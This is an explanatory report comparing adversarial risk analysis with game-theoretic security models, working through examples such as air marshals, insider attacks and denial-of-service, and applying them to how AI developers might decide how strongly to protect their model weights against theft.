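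But his estimate of that chance may depend on what he thinks DHS expects of him, which depends on what he thinks DHS thinks he expects, and so on without end. Level-k reasoning counts these steps. A level-0 player doesn't think about the opponent. A level-1 player chooses the best reply to a level-0 opponent, a level-2 player the best reply to a level-1 opponent, and so on.

Assume that each side knows the other's values and that a level-0 DHS would toss a coin.

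| Player | What the player expects | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| Level-1 terrorist | 50% chance of marshals | Attempt a hijacking (worth 40, against 30 for staying at home) |
| Level-2 DHS | An attempt | Marshals |
| Level-3 terrorist | Marshals | Stay at home (an attempt is worth 16) |
| Level-4 DHS | No attempt | No marshals |

A level-5 terrorist would attempt a hijacking again. Because the predicted choice keeps changing as the level rises, reasoning through more levels doesn't help DHS unless it knows roughly where the terrorist stops. Banks and colleagues, citing Stahl and Wilson's work on players in experimental games, report that people rarely go beyond level 2 except in highly structured games such as chess. An intelligence agency with a planning staff might go further.

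Rios and Rios Insua advise the defender to keep adding steps as long as she has information for them. When it runs out, she should assign the next probability directly, spreading it evenly over the possibilities if she knows nothing. She should then check whether other reasonable probabilities would change her decision. In their example, DHS thinks one type of terrorist can analyse DHS's problem. It doesn't know how the other type would analyse it, so it judges directly that this type thinks marshals are more likely than not.

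Each extra step also requires the analyst to estimate another set of values, outcome probabilities and beliefs, and these get harder to judge with each step. She has to estimate what the terrorist wants, then what he thinks DHS wants, then what he thinks DHS thinks he wants.

She can mix several levels instead of choosing one. Suppose DHS thinks there is a 60% chance that the terrorist is at level 1 and a 40% chance that he is at level 3. The chance of an attempt is then 60%, so DHS should use marshals. It should go without them only if it puts the chance of level 3 above 69%. DHS can act on a rough judgement of whether the chance is that high, which is much easier than working out exactly how the terrorist thinks.

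The mixture can include attackers who don't reason strategically. If DHS has records of their past attacks, it can use them to forecast the next one. Suppose an attacker has hit airports six times and railway stations twice. The analyst adds a starting count of one to each, so that she doesn't rule out a target on thin evidence, and forecasts an airport next with probability 7/10. This works only if the attacker keeps choosing targets as he did before, whatever the defence. The mixture could also include attackers who play an equilibrium, as game theorists assume, or who misjudge risks in ways psychologists have described.

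A defender who faces the same attacker repeatedly can also learn how he thinks. In *Adversarial Graph Traversal*, Banks, Ceyhan and colleagues (2026) simulate a military commander who leads a convoy through a grid of 36 road junctions. She earns a reward at each new junction, and each road she takes reduces her total. At every turn, an insurgent cuts the reward at one neighbouring junction by 30%. He either picks the best junction or, expecting her to avoid that one, picks the second best. She starts by giving each type of insurgent a 50% chance, then updates these odds based on the rewards she gets.

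On 100 simulated networks, commanders earned about 70 points on average without an insurgent and 30 to 40 with one. Allowing for an insurgent raised their score by about 5 points when one was present and lowered it by nearly as much when none was. The simulation also favored the method, because the insurgent was always one of the two types the commander considered.

### Recovery and several attackers

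Defenders can often act again after an attack, as in the bioterrorism model by Parnell, Smith and Moxley. The analyst solves such a defend–attack–defend model by working backwards, first finding the best response to each possible outcome, then using those responses to value the defender's initial preparations.

Joshi and colleagues apply this to employees who harm their own organisation. The organisation chooses between software that flags unusual activity, security training and random audits. An insider then chooses a small, medium or large attack. Afterwards the organisation may or may not find out who did it, and it decides how far to upgrade its defences. In the first version, the organisation directly estimates the probability of each attack. This table gives each measure's expected utility, with the probability of each attack size in brackets.

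| Measure | Small attack | Medium attack | Large attack | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging software | −13 (80%) | −0.25 (15%) | 11.5 (5%) | −9.9 |
| Training | −23.5 (20%) | −7.5 (60%) | 8 (20%) | −7.6 |
| Random audits | −62.5 (50%) | −53 (40%) | −43.5 (10%) | −56.8 |

Training scores best overall, even though the flagging software scores better against attacks of every size. This is only because the organisation forecasts that the software would push most insiders into small attacks, which have the worst scores.

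This is a strange reason to mark the software down. Small attacks score worst because they are more likely to succeed and harder to trace, but in the example a successful small theft counts as just as bad as a large one. If large thefts counted for more, the software could easily be the better choice. The forecast decides the result here only because of how the organisation scored the damage.

Joshi and colleagues then derive the forecast from the insider's own decision. He can see the organisation's preparations but has to guess its response, so the forecast again depends on what he thinks the organisation thinks. Their second model includes workplace culture, because staff who feel spied on may stop reporting suspicious behaviour or turn against their employer.

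When there are several attackers, the analyst can treat a team that works together as one attacker and forecast each lone attacker separately. She must not confuse several attackers with one attacker of unknown type. If two independent attackers have a 20% and a 30% chance of attacking, the chance of at least one attack is 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 44%. If there is only one attacker, who is equally likely to be the 20% type or the 30% type, the chance of an attack is 25%.

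### A rival and a denial-of-service attack

Rios Insua, Couce-Vieira and colleagues (2019) work through a business case in *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity*. The defender is a Spanish document-management firm with 60 staff and 90 computers. The firm worries about fires, computer viruses and a competitor that might launch denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic until customers can't reach it.

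The analysis assigns fires and viruses ordinary probabilities that don't depend on anyone's intentions. For example, fire-brigade records from the city of Vitoria give a chance of fire of about 2% a year. The analysis models decision-making only for the competitor.

The firm can buy an anti-fire system for €1,500, a firewall for €2,250 and safety procedures for €2,000. It can also subscribe to a service that absorbs hostile traffic, in one of four sizes. The firm can either buy or skip each of the first three, and it has five choices for the service (including none), so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 5 = 40 portfolios. It can combine each portfolio with one of three insurance policies or go uninsured.

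The competitor chooses how many attacks to make, from 0 to 30, and each costs him €792. An attack lasts about four hours, has an average strength of 5 gigabits per second, and works only if it is stronger than the firm's protection. The firm would lose its whole market share, worth €1.5 million, after five to eight days offline, and the competitor would gain whatever the firm lost. Each attack also has a 0.2% chance of exposing him, which would cost him about €2.43 million.

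Rios Insua and colleagues assigned ranges to most of the competitor's numbers and simulated 1,000 competitors. The averages in the last column are calculated from the attack probabilities they published.

| Protection | Cost | Chance of no attack | Average number of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €0 | 0 | 27.8 |
| 2 gbps | €2,400 | 0 | 27.8 |
| 5 gbps | €3,600 | 0 | 26.6 |
| 10 gbps | €4,800 | 0 | 21.3 |
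| 1,000 gbps (1 tbps) | €12,000 | 1 | 0 |

All 1,000 simulated competitors attack if the firm has 10 gbps of protection or less, and none does if it has 1 tbps. The best portfolio is the 1 tbps service with a firewall, an anti-fire system and comprehensive insurance, but without the safety procedures. It has an expected utility of 0.9954, on a scale where 1 means no costs and 0 means losing €7 million. Buying nothing scores 0.8246. Under the paper's utility formula, the two scores are equivalent to certain losses of about €20,000 and €820,000.

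Surprisingly, everyone attacks at 10 Gbps. Under the paper's central figures, only about 3% of attacks would succeed. Each success would be worth roughly €40,000, so an attack would earn about €1,200 on average. Launching it would cost €792, and the risk of exposure would add an average cost of €4,860. A competitor who cared only about his average profit would usually not attack.

The simulated competitors seem to attack anyway because the researchers assumed that they are strongly risk-seeking. If the real competitor isn't, the €4,800 service might deter him as well as the €12,000 one. The firm also had no option between 10 and 1,000 Gbps, though a 20 Gbps service would have stopped nearly every attack of the strength the researchers assumed.

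The order of the top portfolios is less certain than their four-decimal scores make it appear. The second-best portfolio, which has traditional insurance instead of comprehensive, scores 0.9950, a difference from the best worth about €1,800. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations for each combination, and only about 22 of those would have included a fire, so a few more or fewer fires could change the order. The gap between the best portfolio and buying nothing is far too large to be explained by chance variation in the number of fires.

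The preprint these figures come from also contains a small error. It describes the firm as risk-averse, but its utility formula makes the firm mildly risk-seeking. Under the formula, a certain loss of €2.66 million is as bad as a 50% chance of losing €7 million, which is an average loss of €3.5 million. Correcting this would make protection look more valuable, so the error doesn't undermine the main recommendation.

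Rios Insua and colleagues present the case as a template. They simplified it and disguised the data for confidentiality. Where they had no data, they relied on expert judgement, including for the 0.2% chance of exposure. They recommend changing the inputs to see whether the best portfolio changes, but they don't report doing so. The competitor's willingness to take risks would be a good input to change first.

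## How does it differ from game-theoretic security models?

Game theorists also model attackers who respond to defences. Police at Los Angeles International Airport have used one of their models, the Stackelberg security game, to place checkpoints since 2007. The statisticians who developed adversarial risk analysis (ARA) object that game theory assumes too much about what each side knows. This objection is fair for some game models but not for those most like ARA. A Bayesian Stackelberg game and ARA lead to the same choice if the attacker can see the defence and the analyst starts from the same assumptions about the attacker.

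### Nash and Stackelberg solutions

Suppose an AI developer can install a tracing system on its servers for $1 million. The system can't stop a theft, but it would identify the thief afterwards. A theft costs the developer $2 million. The thief gains $1 million if he isn't identified and loses $1 million if he is. This table gives the results in millions of dollars, with the developer's first.

| | Thief steals | Thief stays away |
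|---|---|---|
| No tracing | −2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Tracing | −3, −1 | −1, 0 |

The story is invented, but the incentives match those in an example from *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014).

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither side could improve on by changing its own strategy alone. If each side chooses without seeing the other's choice, the developer saves $1 million by not tracing, whatever the thief does. The thief can work this out, so he steals, and the developer loses $2 million. The game's only Nash equilibrium is for the developer not to trace and the thief to steal.

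In a Stackelberg game, one player commits first and the other responds after seeing the commitment. A thief who can see the tracing system stays away, so the developer loses only the $1 million it paid for the system. The developer can cut that to $500,000 by tracing a randomly chosen half of its servers. If the thief knows the share but not which servers are traced, his average gain from stealing is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0. Game theorists usually assume that an indifferent attacker does what suits the defender, and the developer could ensure that the thief stays away by tracing 51%.

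Under that convention, a defender who commits first never does worse than in a Nash equilibrium, because she could always commit to her Nash strategy.

The two models also differ in what each side has to know. In the Stackelberg game, the developer must know the thief's payoffs, but the thief only has to see the defence. In the simultaneous game, the thief must also know the developer's payoffs, because he uses them to work out that the developer won't do any tracing. Korzhyk and colleagues think that assumption is much harder to justify in practice, and suggest it may be why the models in use are Stackelberg games.

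### Attackers of unknown type

In a Bayesian game, a player can be one of several types, each with its own payoffs. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 30% chance that the thief works for a government. A government thief gains $1 million whether or not anyone identifies him, so tracing can't deter him. The developer's expected loss is $2 million with no tracing, $1.1 million (0.5 + 0.3 × 2) if it traces half its servers, and $1.6 million if it traces them all. Tracing half is the best of the three unless the chance of a government thief is above 75%.

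This is a Bayesian Stackelberg game, and the thief doesn't need to know the 30% figure because he can see the tracing. When neither side can see what the other is doing, the usual solution is a Bayes–Nash equilibrium, in which every type on each side plays its best strategy given everyone else's. This requires both sides to start from the same probabilities for the types, called a common prior.

| Model | What the defender has to know or judge | What the attacker has to know |
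|---|---|---|
| Nash | The attacker's exact payoffs | The defender's exact payoffs |
| Stackelberg | The attacker's exact payoffs | The defence |
| Bayes–Nash | The possible types on both sides and their probabilities | The same types and probabilities |
| Bayesian Stackelberg | The possible attackers and the probability of each | The defence |
| ARA, visible defence | Probabilities for the attacker's aims and beliefs | The defence |
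| ARA, hidden defence | The same, plus probabilities for what he expects her to do | Nothing in particular |

In the Nash and Bayes–Nash rows, the facts must also be common knowledge, meaning that each side knows them, knows that the other side knows them, and so on.

### Are the criticisms of game theory fair?

Banks and colleagues list eight criticisms of game theory but concede that none of them is decisive.

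Proponents of adversarial risk analysis first object that common knowledge is an unrealistic assumption, since attackers hide what they want and what they know. This is a serious problem for Nash and Bayes–Nash equilibria. For example, a thief planning to steal model weights won't agree with the developer on the probability that the thief is a spy. But a Bayesian Stackelberg game doesn't require that agreement, and it lets the developer be uncertain about the attacker, so most of the objection does not apply to it.

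They also object that a game can have several equilibria, and a player can't tell which one the opponent has in mind. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road are safe if both keep left or both keep right, but they can't determine from the theory which to choose. Korzhyk and colleagues show that this problem disappears in a large class of security games, where the attacker picks one target and guarding that target always helps the defender and hurts him. The defender can take her strategy from any equilibrium and the attacker can take his from any other, and the two still form an equilibrium. If a guard who can cover a group of targets can also cover just part of it, the defender's best Stackelberg strategy is also a Nash strategy, so she needn't worry about whether the attacker is watching.

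The tracing game falls outside this class because tracing doesn't reduce the damage from a theft. Tracing works only by deterrence, so it has no effect on a thief who can't see it.

The result also fails when the attacker can hit several targets at once. In one of the paper's examples, the defender has one guard for three targets, and the attacker can hit two of them. If he hits the first target, she loses 11 if it is unguarded and 10 if it is guarded. If he hits either of the others, she loses 3 if it is unguarded and nothing if it is guarded. When the attacker can't see her plan, she never guards the first target, because guarding it reduces her loss by only 1. He always hits it, and she loses 12.5 on average. When he can see her plan, she should guard the first target two-thirds of the time. He then attacks the other two instead, and her average loss falls to 5.

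Korzhyk and colleagues also generated 1,000 random games with ten targets for each of many settings. With one attack at a time, the Stackelberg strategy was nearly always also a Nash strategy, with exceptions in fewer than 6% of games in every setting. Exceptions were much more common with two or three attacks at once. For example, a state that tries to bribe an engineer while it breaks into a server is making two attacks at once.

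Another complaint is that real people don't play equilibria. Game theorists have responded with models of attackers who make mistakes. In a quantal response model, an attacker is more likely to choose better targets but doesn't always choose the best one. Sinha, Fang and colleagues (2018), in *Stackelberg Security Games*, a survey of the field, give a version in which the chance of an attack on target *t* is proportional to

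e^(w × c_t + a_t)

Here c_t is the chance that the target is guarded, a_t is how attractive it is, and w is a negative number that measures how strongly guarding deters attackers. If two targets have attractiveness 1 and 0, w is −4, and the defender guards each target half of the time, the attacker picks the first with probability 73%. If she guards the first 70% of the time and the second 30%, this falls to 35%. A perfectly rational attacker would always pick the second target once it became even slightly better.

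Analysts can estimate w and a_t from past attacks, and researchers have used such models against poachers, who strike often. The models would be harder to fit to thefts of AI model weights, because there have been so few. An analyst using ARA could put the same model of a fallible attacker into her simulation, but would have the same shortage of data.

Banks and colleagues also point out that game solutions can be very sensitive to the attacker's payoffs. If the thief in the tracing game would gain $1.2 million instead of $1 million, tracing half the servers no longer deters him, and the developer loses $2.5 million. Suppose instead that the developer thinks the thief's gain is equally likely to be anywhere from $0.5 million to $1.5 million. Tracing half the servers then leaves a 50% chance of theft and an expected loss of $1.5 million. Tracing 60% deters the thief across the whole range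 and costs $600,000.

An analyst using ARA and a game theorist who gave each possible gain its own type would both find the 60% solution. So would an analyst using robust optimisation, which in its simplest form means setting a range for each unknown number and picking the defence with the best worst-case result within those ranges. Banks and colleagues report that ARA's solutions tend to be more robust than Nash equilibria because the equilibria rest on single estimates of the attacker's payoffs. This is an advantage over the simplest game models but not over the Bayesian and robust ones.

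ARA can need fewer probability distributions than a Bayesian game, but it may not be less work. Joshi and colleagues write that in a basic simultaneous game with *n* players, ARA needs *n* − 1 distributions, while a Bayesian game needs *n* × (*n* − 1), or 4 compared with 20 for five players. However, forecasting each opponent's move may require several other distributions. Banks and colleagues count four inputs for two players in traditional game theory and seven in a level-2 ARA analysis.

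### Why the methods agree when the attacker sees the defence

Banks and colleagues prove that ARA and the Bayesian game recommend the same defence when the attacker sees the defence before choosing an attack. The proof only requires adding the same numbers in a different order.

Write π(τ) for the probability that the attacker is of type τ, and a\*(d, τ) for that type's best attack against defence *d*. Let V(d, a) be the defender's expected utility if she chooses *d* and he chooses *a*. In the Bayesian game, she values each defence by averaging over the types:

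Value of *d* = sum over τ of π(τ) × V(d, a\*(d, τ))

Many types may choose the same attack, so she can group them by the attack they choose:

Value of *d* = sum over *a* of V(d, a) × [total π(τ) of the types whose best attack against *d* is *a*]

The quantity in square brackets is the probability that the attacker chooses *a* when facing defence *d*, which in ARA is the attack forecast p(a|d). The two methods therefore agree on the value of each defence and pick the same one.

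In Wang and Neil's example of an organisation protecting its information, a game theorist would call the five simulated attackers five types, each with a probability of 20%. Without protection, four of them attack, and each attack costs the organisation 160 on average, so the expected loss is 4 × 0.2 × 160 = 128, the same as in the ARA calculation.

Wang and Neil note that ARA's solution need not be a Nash equilibrium, because the players don't share full knowledge. This is true when ARA is compared with a game in which the attacker's payoffs are known, but a game theorist who was just as unsure about the attacker would reach the same answer as ARA.

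ARA can therefore help an analyst who already uses a Bayesian Stackelberg game only by changing how she builds her prior. Game theorists often take the list of attacker types and their probabilities as given, while ARA gives her a procedure for constructing them. The procedure is useful if it makes her think of attackers she would have missed, but not if she ends up with the same guesses she would have made without it.

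The two methods can also handle decisions of very different sizes. Sinha and colleagues describe airport screening problems with more than 10³³ possible defences, and much of the research on security games is about how to search sets that large. The ARA case of the Spanish document-management firm had 160 combinations of protection and insurance to compare. An AI developer deciding whether to build an isolated network is closer to the second case and has little need for specialised search algorithms.

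### When the attacker can't see the defence

Adversarial risk analysis (ARA) and game theory can disagree in simultaneous games even if they start from the same probabilities. Wang (2011), in *Two Applications of Adversarial Risk Analysis*, works through a case in which a convoy commander picks one of two routes and an insurgent picks one to mine. Each side could have either of two sets of payoffs. Wang compares three methods: averaging the payoffs and finding the Nash equilibrium, finding the Bayes–Nash equilibrium, and a form of ARA in which the commander imagines the insurgent analysing her problem as she analyses his. The last column is for a commander with the less likely set of payoffs.

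| Method | Forecast chance of a mine on route 1 | How often she should take route 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nash, with average payoffs | 30.2% | 52% |
| Bayes–Nash | 30.1% | 58% |
| ARA | 30.0% | 100% |

The forecasts are almost identical, but the recommended decisions are very different. In a Bayes–Nash equilibrium, the commander randomises so that the insurgent can't exploit her habits. In ARA, she forecasts his behaviour and takes whichever route scores better against that forecast. Here route 1 scores better, by 4.9 to 4.8, so she gains very little by choosing it.

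She could also lose by taking route 1 every day, because an insurgent who noticed would start mining it. Wang's model doesn't account for this because it covers a single trip. A developer that audits staff access to its weights faces a similar problem, since employees can learn which days have no audits. If it uses ARA to plan the audits, it should include random schedules among its options and assume that insiders will learn the pattern.

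### What attackers can see of an AI developer's defences

Researchers disagree about which kind of game suits computer security. Wang and Neil use a sequential game, in which the attacker moves after seeing the defence. According to *The Mysteries of Security Games* (2016), researchers studying network malware usually assume that both sides move at once. The same paper points out that a Stackelberg game is appropriate only if the attacker watches the defender, which he can't do if, for example, the police are in plain clothes.

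For an AI developer, the answer depends on the control and on who is attacking.

| Control | What attackers can see | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Any customer can test them with as many prompts as he likes | Sequential |
| Identity checks | The requirements are visible at sign-up, but some background checks may not be | Mostly sequential |
| Review of past usage | Little, until the developer closes an account | Simultaneous |
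| Internal network controls | Outsiders see little, but insiders may see a lot | Simultaneous for outsiders, sequential for many insiders |

Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, say that attackers in security most commonly know some of the defences and have to guess the rest, and that almost nobody has perfect knowledge of a system except perhaps insiders. An analyst can combine the two models by simulating attackers who see the refusals but are uncertain about the network.

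She can also put a probability on the attacker finding out about a control, as Korzhyk and colleagues suggest. Suppose a thief in the original tracing game stays away if he learns that half the servers have tracing, but otherwise assumes there is none and steals. If he learns of it with probability *p*, the developer loses an average of $0.5 million + $2 million × (1 − *p*) with tracing and $2 million without it. Tracing is worth buying if *p* is above 25%, and announcing the system might matter more than extending it to more servers.

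But the announcement has to be believable. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016) models a defender who can commit only to what the attacker can observe. If several strategies look the same to the attacker, he will expect her to use the one that suits her best, so she can't credibly promise a different one. An AI developer can commit to identity checks, since customers would notice if the checks stopped. But outsiders can't tell whether it has kept a promise about its internal network, so the promise may not deter them. An independent audit could fix this by confirming to outsiders that the control exists, ideally without revealing how to get around it.

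### Kadane and Larkey against Harsanyi

The dispute about whether to forecast an opponent's moves or look for an equilibrium is older than ARA. In *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, Kadane and Larkey (1982) took a probability to be one person's degree of belief. On that basis, they proposed forecasting the other players' moves and suggested using psychology to do it. According to *Prediction, Bayesian Deliberation and Correlated Equilibrium*, Kadane and Larkey considered the other players' rationality an empirical question and pointed out that even perfectly rational players need not end up in a Nash equilibrium.

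John Harsanyi, who had developed the theory of Bayesian games, replied in the same journal issue. In *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, Harsanyi (1982) argued that Kadane and Larkey were ignoring the important information that players are rational and expect each other to be. He added that game theory could help a player form reasonable expectations even about opponents who were not fully rational.

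Wang quotes a related objection from the economist Roger Myerson, who argued that forecasting an opponent leads to an endless regress of guesses about guesses. Myerson concluded that a player would have to solve both players' problems at once, which means finding an equilibrium.

In the example of undercover air marshals, reasoning step by step led DHS from marshals to no marshals and back again. The equilibrium ends this cycle. DHS puts marshals on 71% of flights, which makes the terrorist indifferent between trying a hijacking and staying at home. The terrorist tries with a probability of 31%, which makes DHS indifferent between using marshals and not.

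But DHS can't derive those numbers from Harsanyi's information. Every choice in this game is the best reply to some guess about the other side, so knowing that both sides are rational doesn't rule out any choice. DHS also has to assume that each side guesses the other's probabilities correctly. It is hard to see why a terrorist would, so Kadane and Larkey have the stronger argument here.

The equilibrium is still useful as protection against a bad forecast. If DHS correctly forecasts a 60% chance of an attempt, putting marshals on every flight scores about 75, against 70 for the equilibrium mix. If it wrongly expects no attempt and removes all the marshals, it scores 28, against 59 for the equilibrium mix. A defender with good intelligence should use her forecast, while one with almost none might prefer to randomise. ARA also allows her to combine the two approaches by assigning some probability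 to an attacker who plays the equilibrium.

Aumann and Dreze (2005), in *Assessing Strategic Risk*, found a subtler problem with Kadane and Larkey's position. Decision theorists usually define someone's probability for an event by the bets she would accept on it. This works for rain, because her bets don't affect the weather. But suppose an AI developer is offered a bet in the form of an insurance policy that pays $10 million if someone steals its model weights. A thief who hears about the policy may expect the developer to take less care and become more likely to try, so the bet would change the probability it was supposed to measure.

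Aumann and Dreze solve this by considering only the strategies the player really has, along with lotteries over those strategies and the game's possible outcomes. If her preferences among these are consistent, she acts as if she assigns probabilities to her opponent's moves and maximises expected utility. ARA's basic approach is therefore coherent, although the theorem does not help analysts find accurate probabilities.

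### Planning for the worst case

Banks and colleagues argue that game theory leads to "pessimistic and expensive solutions" because it assumes the opponent will do the most damaging thing possible. That assumption holds in zero-sum games, where the attacker gains whatever the defender loses, but not in most security games in use, where the attacker does what is best for himself. In the tracing game, for example, the thief doesn't steal if he wouldn't benefit, however much the theft would hurt the developer.

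The complaint does apply to worst-case design, in which the defender ignores how likely each attack is and minimises the maximum damage any attacker could do. Brown and Cox recommended this kind of rule for terrorism when the defender doesn't know what the attacker knows.

The case for it is strongest when the possible loss is enormous. Suppose a hostile state's theft of model weights would do $10 billion of harm, and a developer can spend $50 million on protection that would stop half of all attempts. If *p* is the chance of an attempt that would otherwise succeed, the protection saves *p* × $5 billion on average, so it is worth buying if *p* is above 1%. One competent analyst might put the chance at 0.3% and another at 3%, which would lead to opposite decisions, and the developer may have no way to tell which forecast is better. Wrongly buying the protection would waste up to $50 million,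 but wrongly forgoing it could lead to an irreversible disaster.

But a developer that followed the worst-case rule would pay almost $5 billion for the same protection, even if the chance of an attempt was one in a million. Spending on this protection also leaves less money for other safeguards. If $50 million of safeguards against misuse would prevent $80 million of expected harm, they are the better purchase unless *p* is above 1.6%, but a developer that looks only at the worst case will never make this comparison. Wang adds that a defender who prepares for the worst conceivable opponent does worse than she could against the opponents she is likely to face.

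ARA's supporters are right that this overspends. ARA still accounts for catastrophes, since a large enough loss can outweigh a small probability. Its weakness is that the answer then depends on small probabilities, which analysts estimate worst.

A developer can compromise by using the worst case only within a range of plausible forecasts. One way to do this is minimax regret, which Sinha and colleagues list among the robust methods that game theorists use. Regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice would have, and the rule is to minimize the largest possible regret. Here, with *p* between 0.3% and 3%, buying the protection could turn out up to $35 million worse than not buying it, while not buying could turn out up to $100 million worse than buying, so the developer should buy. Under this rule it would pay up to $82.5 million for the protection, far less than the $5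 billion that pure worst-case design would justify, but only if 3% is a sensible upper limit for *p*.

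## What would it change in decisions about securing model weights?

Nobody appears to have published an adversarial risk analysis (ARA) of how well an AI developer should guard its weights. The closest work is Joshi and colleagues' analysis of disloyal employees, which applies only partly to AI developers. An invented example shows more clearly where ARA's advice would differ from that of other methods, and how easily the advice could change.

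### Routes to a model's capability

RAND sorted its 38 methods of stealing weights into nine categories. Fifteen are conventional hacking, such as exploiting a flaw in outdated software, cracking a password or finding a less well guarded copy of the weights. Others need someone physically present. These range from a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device to armed break-ins and military takeovers. One advantage for the defender is that a leading model's weights fill terabytes of storage, so they are hard to copy out unnoticed.

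Insiders can skip much of this. An outside group can bribe or blackmail an employee, or get its own candidate hired. The experts RAND interviewed generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk, though only two of the 32 specialised in insider risk.

Suppliers are a third way in, because developers rely on other companies' equipment, code and staff. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. They used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. The route was open for several weeks before Anthropic found out and closed it the same day. Nobody took any weights.

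A rival can also copy a model's behaviour without stealing the weights, by training its own model on the answers. The US agencies that accused six Chinese companies of this describe their methods in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). The companies spread their requests across the developers' own interfaces, cloud providers, resellers that hide who the customer is, and grey-market proxies known as "transfer stations". If a developer blocks one pathway, the requests switch automatically to another.

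Attackers can also target research know-how, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal it. Controls that work against one route often do nothing against another. For example, a developer could keep its weights on an isolated network, and a paying customer could still extract much of their value.

### Which attackers developers have planned for

Developers have mostly described their security by naming the attackers it should stop. Until May 2025, Anthropic protected its models' weights against opportunistic theft. With Claude Opus 4, it moved to a stricter standard, ASL-3, aimed at sophisticated attackers who don't work for a state. The company adopted ASL-3 as a precaution and hadn't established that the model needed it.

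Anthropic's security was still well short of stopping governments in 2026. In a risk report that August, the company described sophisticated insiders, and states using chains of previously unknown software flaws, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards, according to Faisal. It added that no leading developer could stop them. Anthropic disputes the outside assessments that placed it at or just below RAND's level 3, saying RAND made them without access to its internal systems. But the company and its critics seem to agree that a capable state could get in.

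Leaving an attacker out of scope can be harmless. If a state would be equally likely to succeed against every defence a developer can afford, it adds about the same expected loss to each and doesn't affect which is best. The omission matters if a more expensive defence would sometimes stop the state, or when the developer is first deciding whether to build a model it can't protect. A list of attackers in scope can't settle either question because it doesn't show how likely anyone is to attack.

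### The published analysis of insiders

In the first version of the example by Joshi and colleagues, the organisation guesses how insiders would respond to each of its three possible defences, and staff training comes out best. In the ARA version, the organisation simulates 1,000 insiders and counts how many prefer each size of attack. The table shows the results, with the scores from the first version in the last column.

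| Measure | Small attack | Medium attack | Large attack | Score with ARA | Score with guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging software | 6.7% | 9.0% | 84.3% | 8.8 | −9.9 |
| Training | 49.9% | 18.9% | 31.2% | −10.6 | −7.6 |
| Random audits | 19.6% | 10.5% | 69.9% | −48.2 | −56.8 |

The best choice is now the software that flags unusual activity. The organisation had guessed that 5% of insiders facing this software would choose a large attack, but in the simulation 84% did. Joshi and colleagues present this as a case where modelling the attacker's reasoning corrects a first intuition.

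The intuition may have been better. Most insiders prefer a large attack on an organisation with the software because they expect it to fail, giving it only about a 5% chance of success. This odd preference comes from the paper's assumptions about what happens afterwards. The insider cares most about whether the organisation upgrades its defences, and he expects it to upgrade after a successful large attack but probably not after a failed one. On the paper's average figures, a large attack that fails and gets him caught is worth about +82 to him, while one that succeeds and gets him caught is worth about −51.

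The attacker in the example also cannot choose not to attack. The general model allows that choice, but the example offers only three sizes of attack, so none of the defences can deter anyone.

In the second model, which adds workplace culture, colleagues may stop an attack before it starts. Combining the paper's probabilities gives an 80% chance of stopping an attack in advance with the software, 59% with training and 35% with audits. Training is the best option in this model, partly because it costs less than the software when there is no attack. The organisation then averages the two models, weighting the first 30% and the second 70%, and training again comes out ahead, by 6.9 to −2.4.

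That last result depends on an arithmetic error. The paper's scores for attacks that colleagues fail to stop don't follow from its own utilities and attack forecasts. With those scores recalculated, training still scores higher than the software in the culture model (−1.3 against −8.2), but the software has the higher average (−3.1 against −4.1). The software stays ahead as long as the first model has a weight above about 26%, so the two options are close to tied.

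An AI developer could still borrow the structure, but would need to replace all the numbers. Its engineers can see many of the controls around them, may resent some of them, and might or might not be caught, and the paper's two models include each of these factors. The developer would also need to change the last stage, in which the organisation responds to the attack, because upgrading the defences doesn't bring stolen weights back. More therefore depends on the first decision than in the paper's example. Joshi and colleagues say that methods for testing how far ARA's advice depends on its inputs still need work. Even examining why one simulated insider made his choice would have helped here.

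### One decision under several methods

The following example is invented, and its three levels of security don't correspond to RAND's. A developer expects at most one attempt to steal its weights, and a successful theft would cost it $1 billion. It thinks the weights are equally likely to be worth any amount from zero to $200 million to the thief. The thief can see the level of security, and attacks if his chance of success multiplied by the value of the weights to him is more than the attack would cost him. Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

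| Security | Cost to developer | Chance that a theft succeeds | Cost to thief | He attacks if the weights are worth more than | Chance of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 10 | 50% | 5 | 10 | 95% |
| Strong | 60 | 20% | 20 | 100 | 50% |
| Very strong | 200 | 5% | 50 | 1,000 | 0 |

The last column is the ARA forecast. The expected total for each level is the cost of the security plus the expected loss from theft:

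Basic: 10 + 0.95 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 485

Strong: 60 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 160

Very strong: 200 + 0 = 200

The developer should choose strong security and accept a 10% chance of losing the weights, because removing that risk would cost $140 million more and save only $100 million on average.

An analyst using the simplest form of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) would apply the 95% chance of an attack under basic security to all three security levels. The next table compares her totals with those from other methods.

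| Method | Basic | Strong | Very strong | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRA, chance of attack fixed at 95% | 485 | 250 | 247.5 | Very strong |
| Stackelberg game, weights worth 120 to the thief | 510 | 260 | 200 | Very strong |
| Stackelberg game, weights worth 90 to the thief | 510 | 60 | 200 | Strong |
| Bayes–Nash game, thief can't see the security | 260 | 160 | 225 | Strong |
| ARA, or Bayesian Stackelberg game | 485 | 160 | 200 | Strong |

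The two simple games show what happens if the analyst replaces the range with a single figure. A thief who values the weights at $120 million attacks strong security, and one who values them at $90 million doesn't. The total for strong security jumps from $60 million to $260 million at a valuation of $100 million, the middle of the developer's range. If the analyst used that average as her best guess, the thief in her model would be indifferent between attacking and not attacking, and her advice would depend on which she assumed he would choose.

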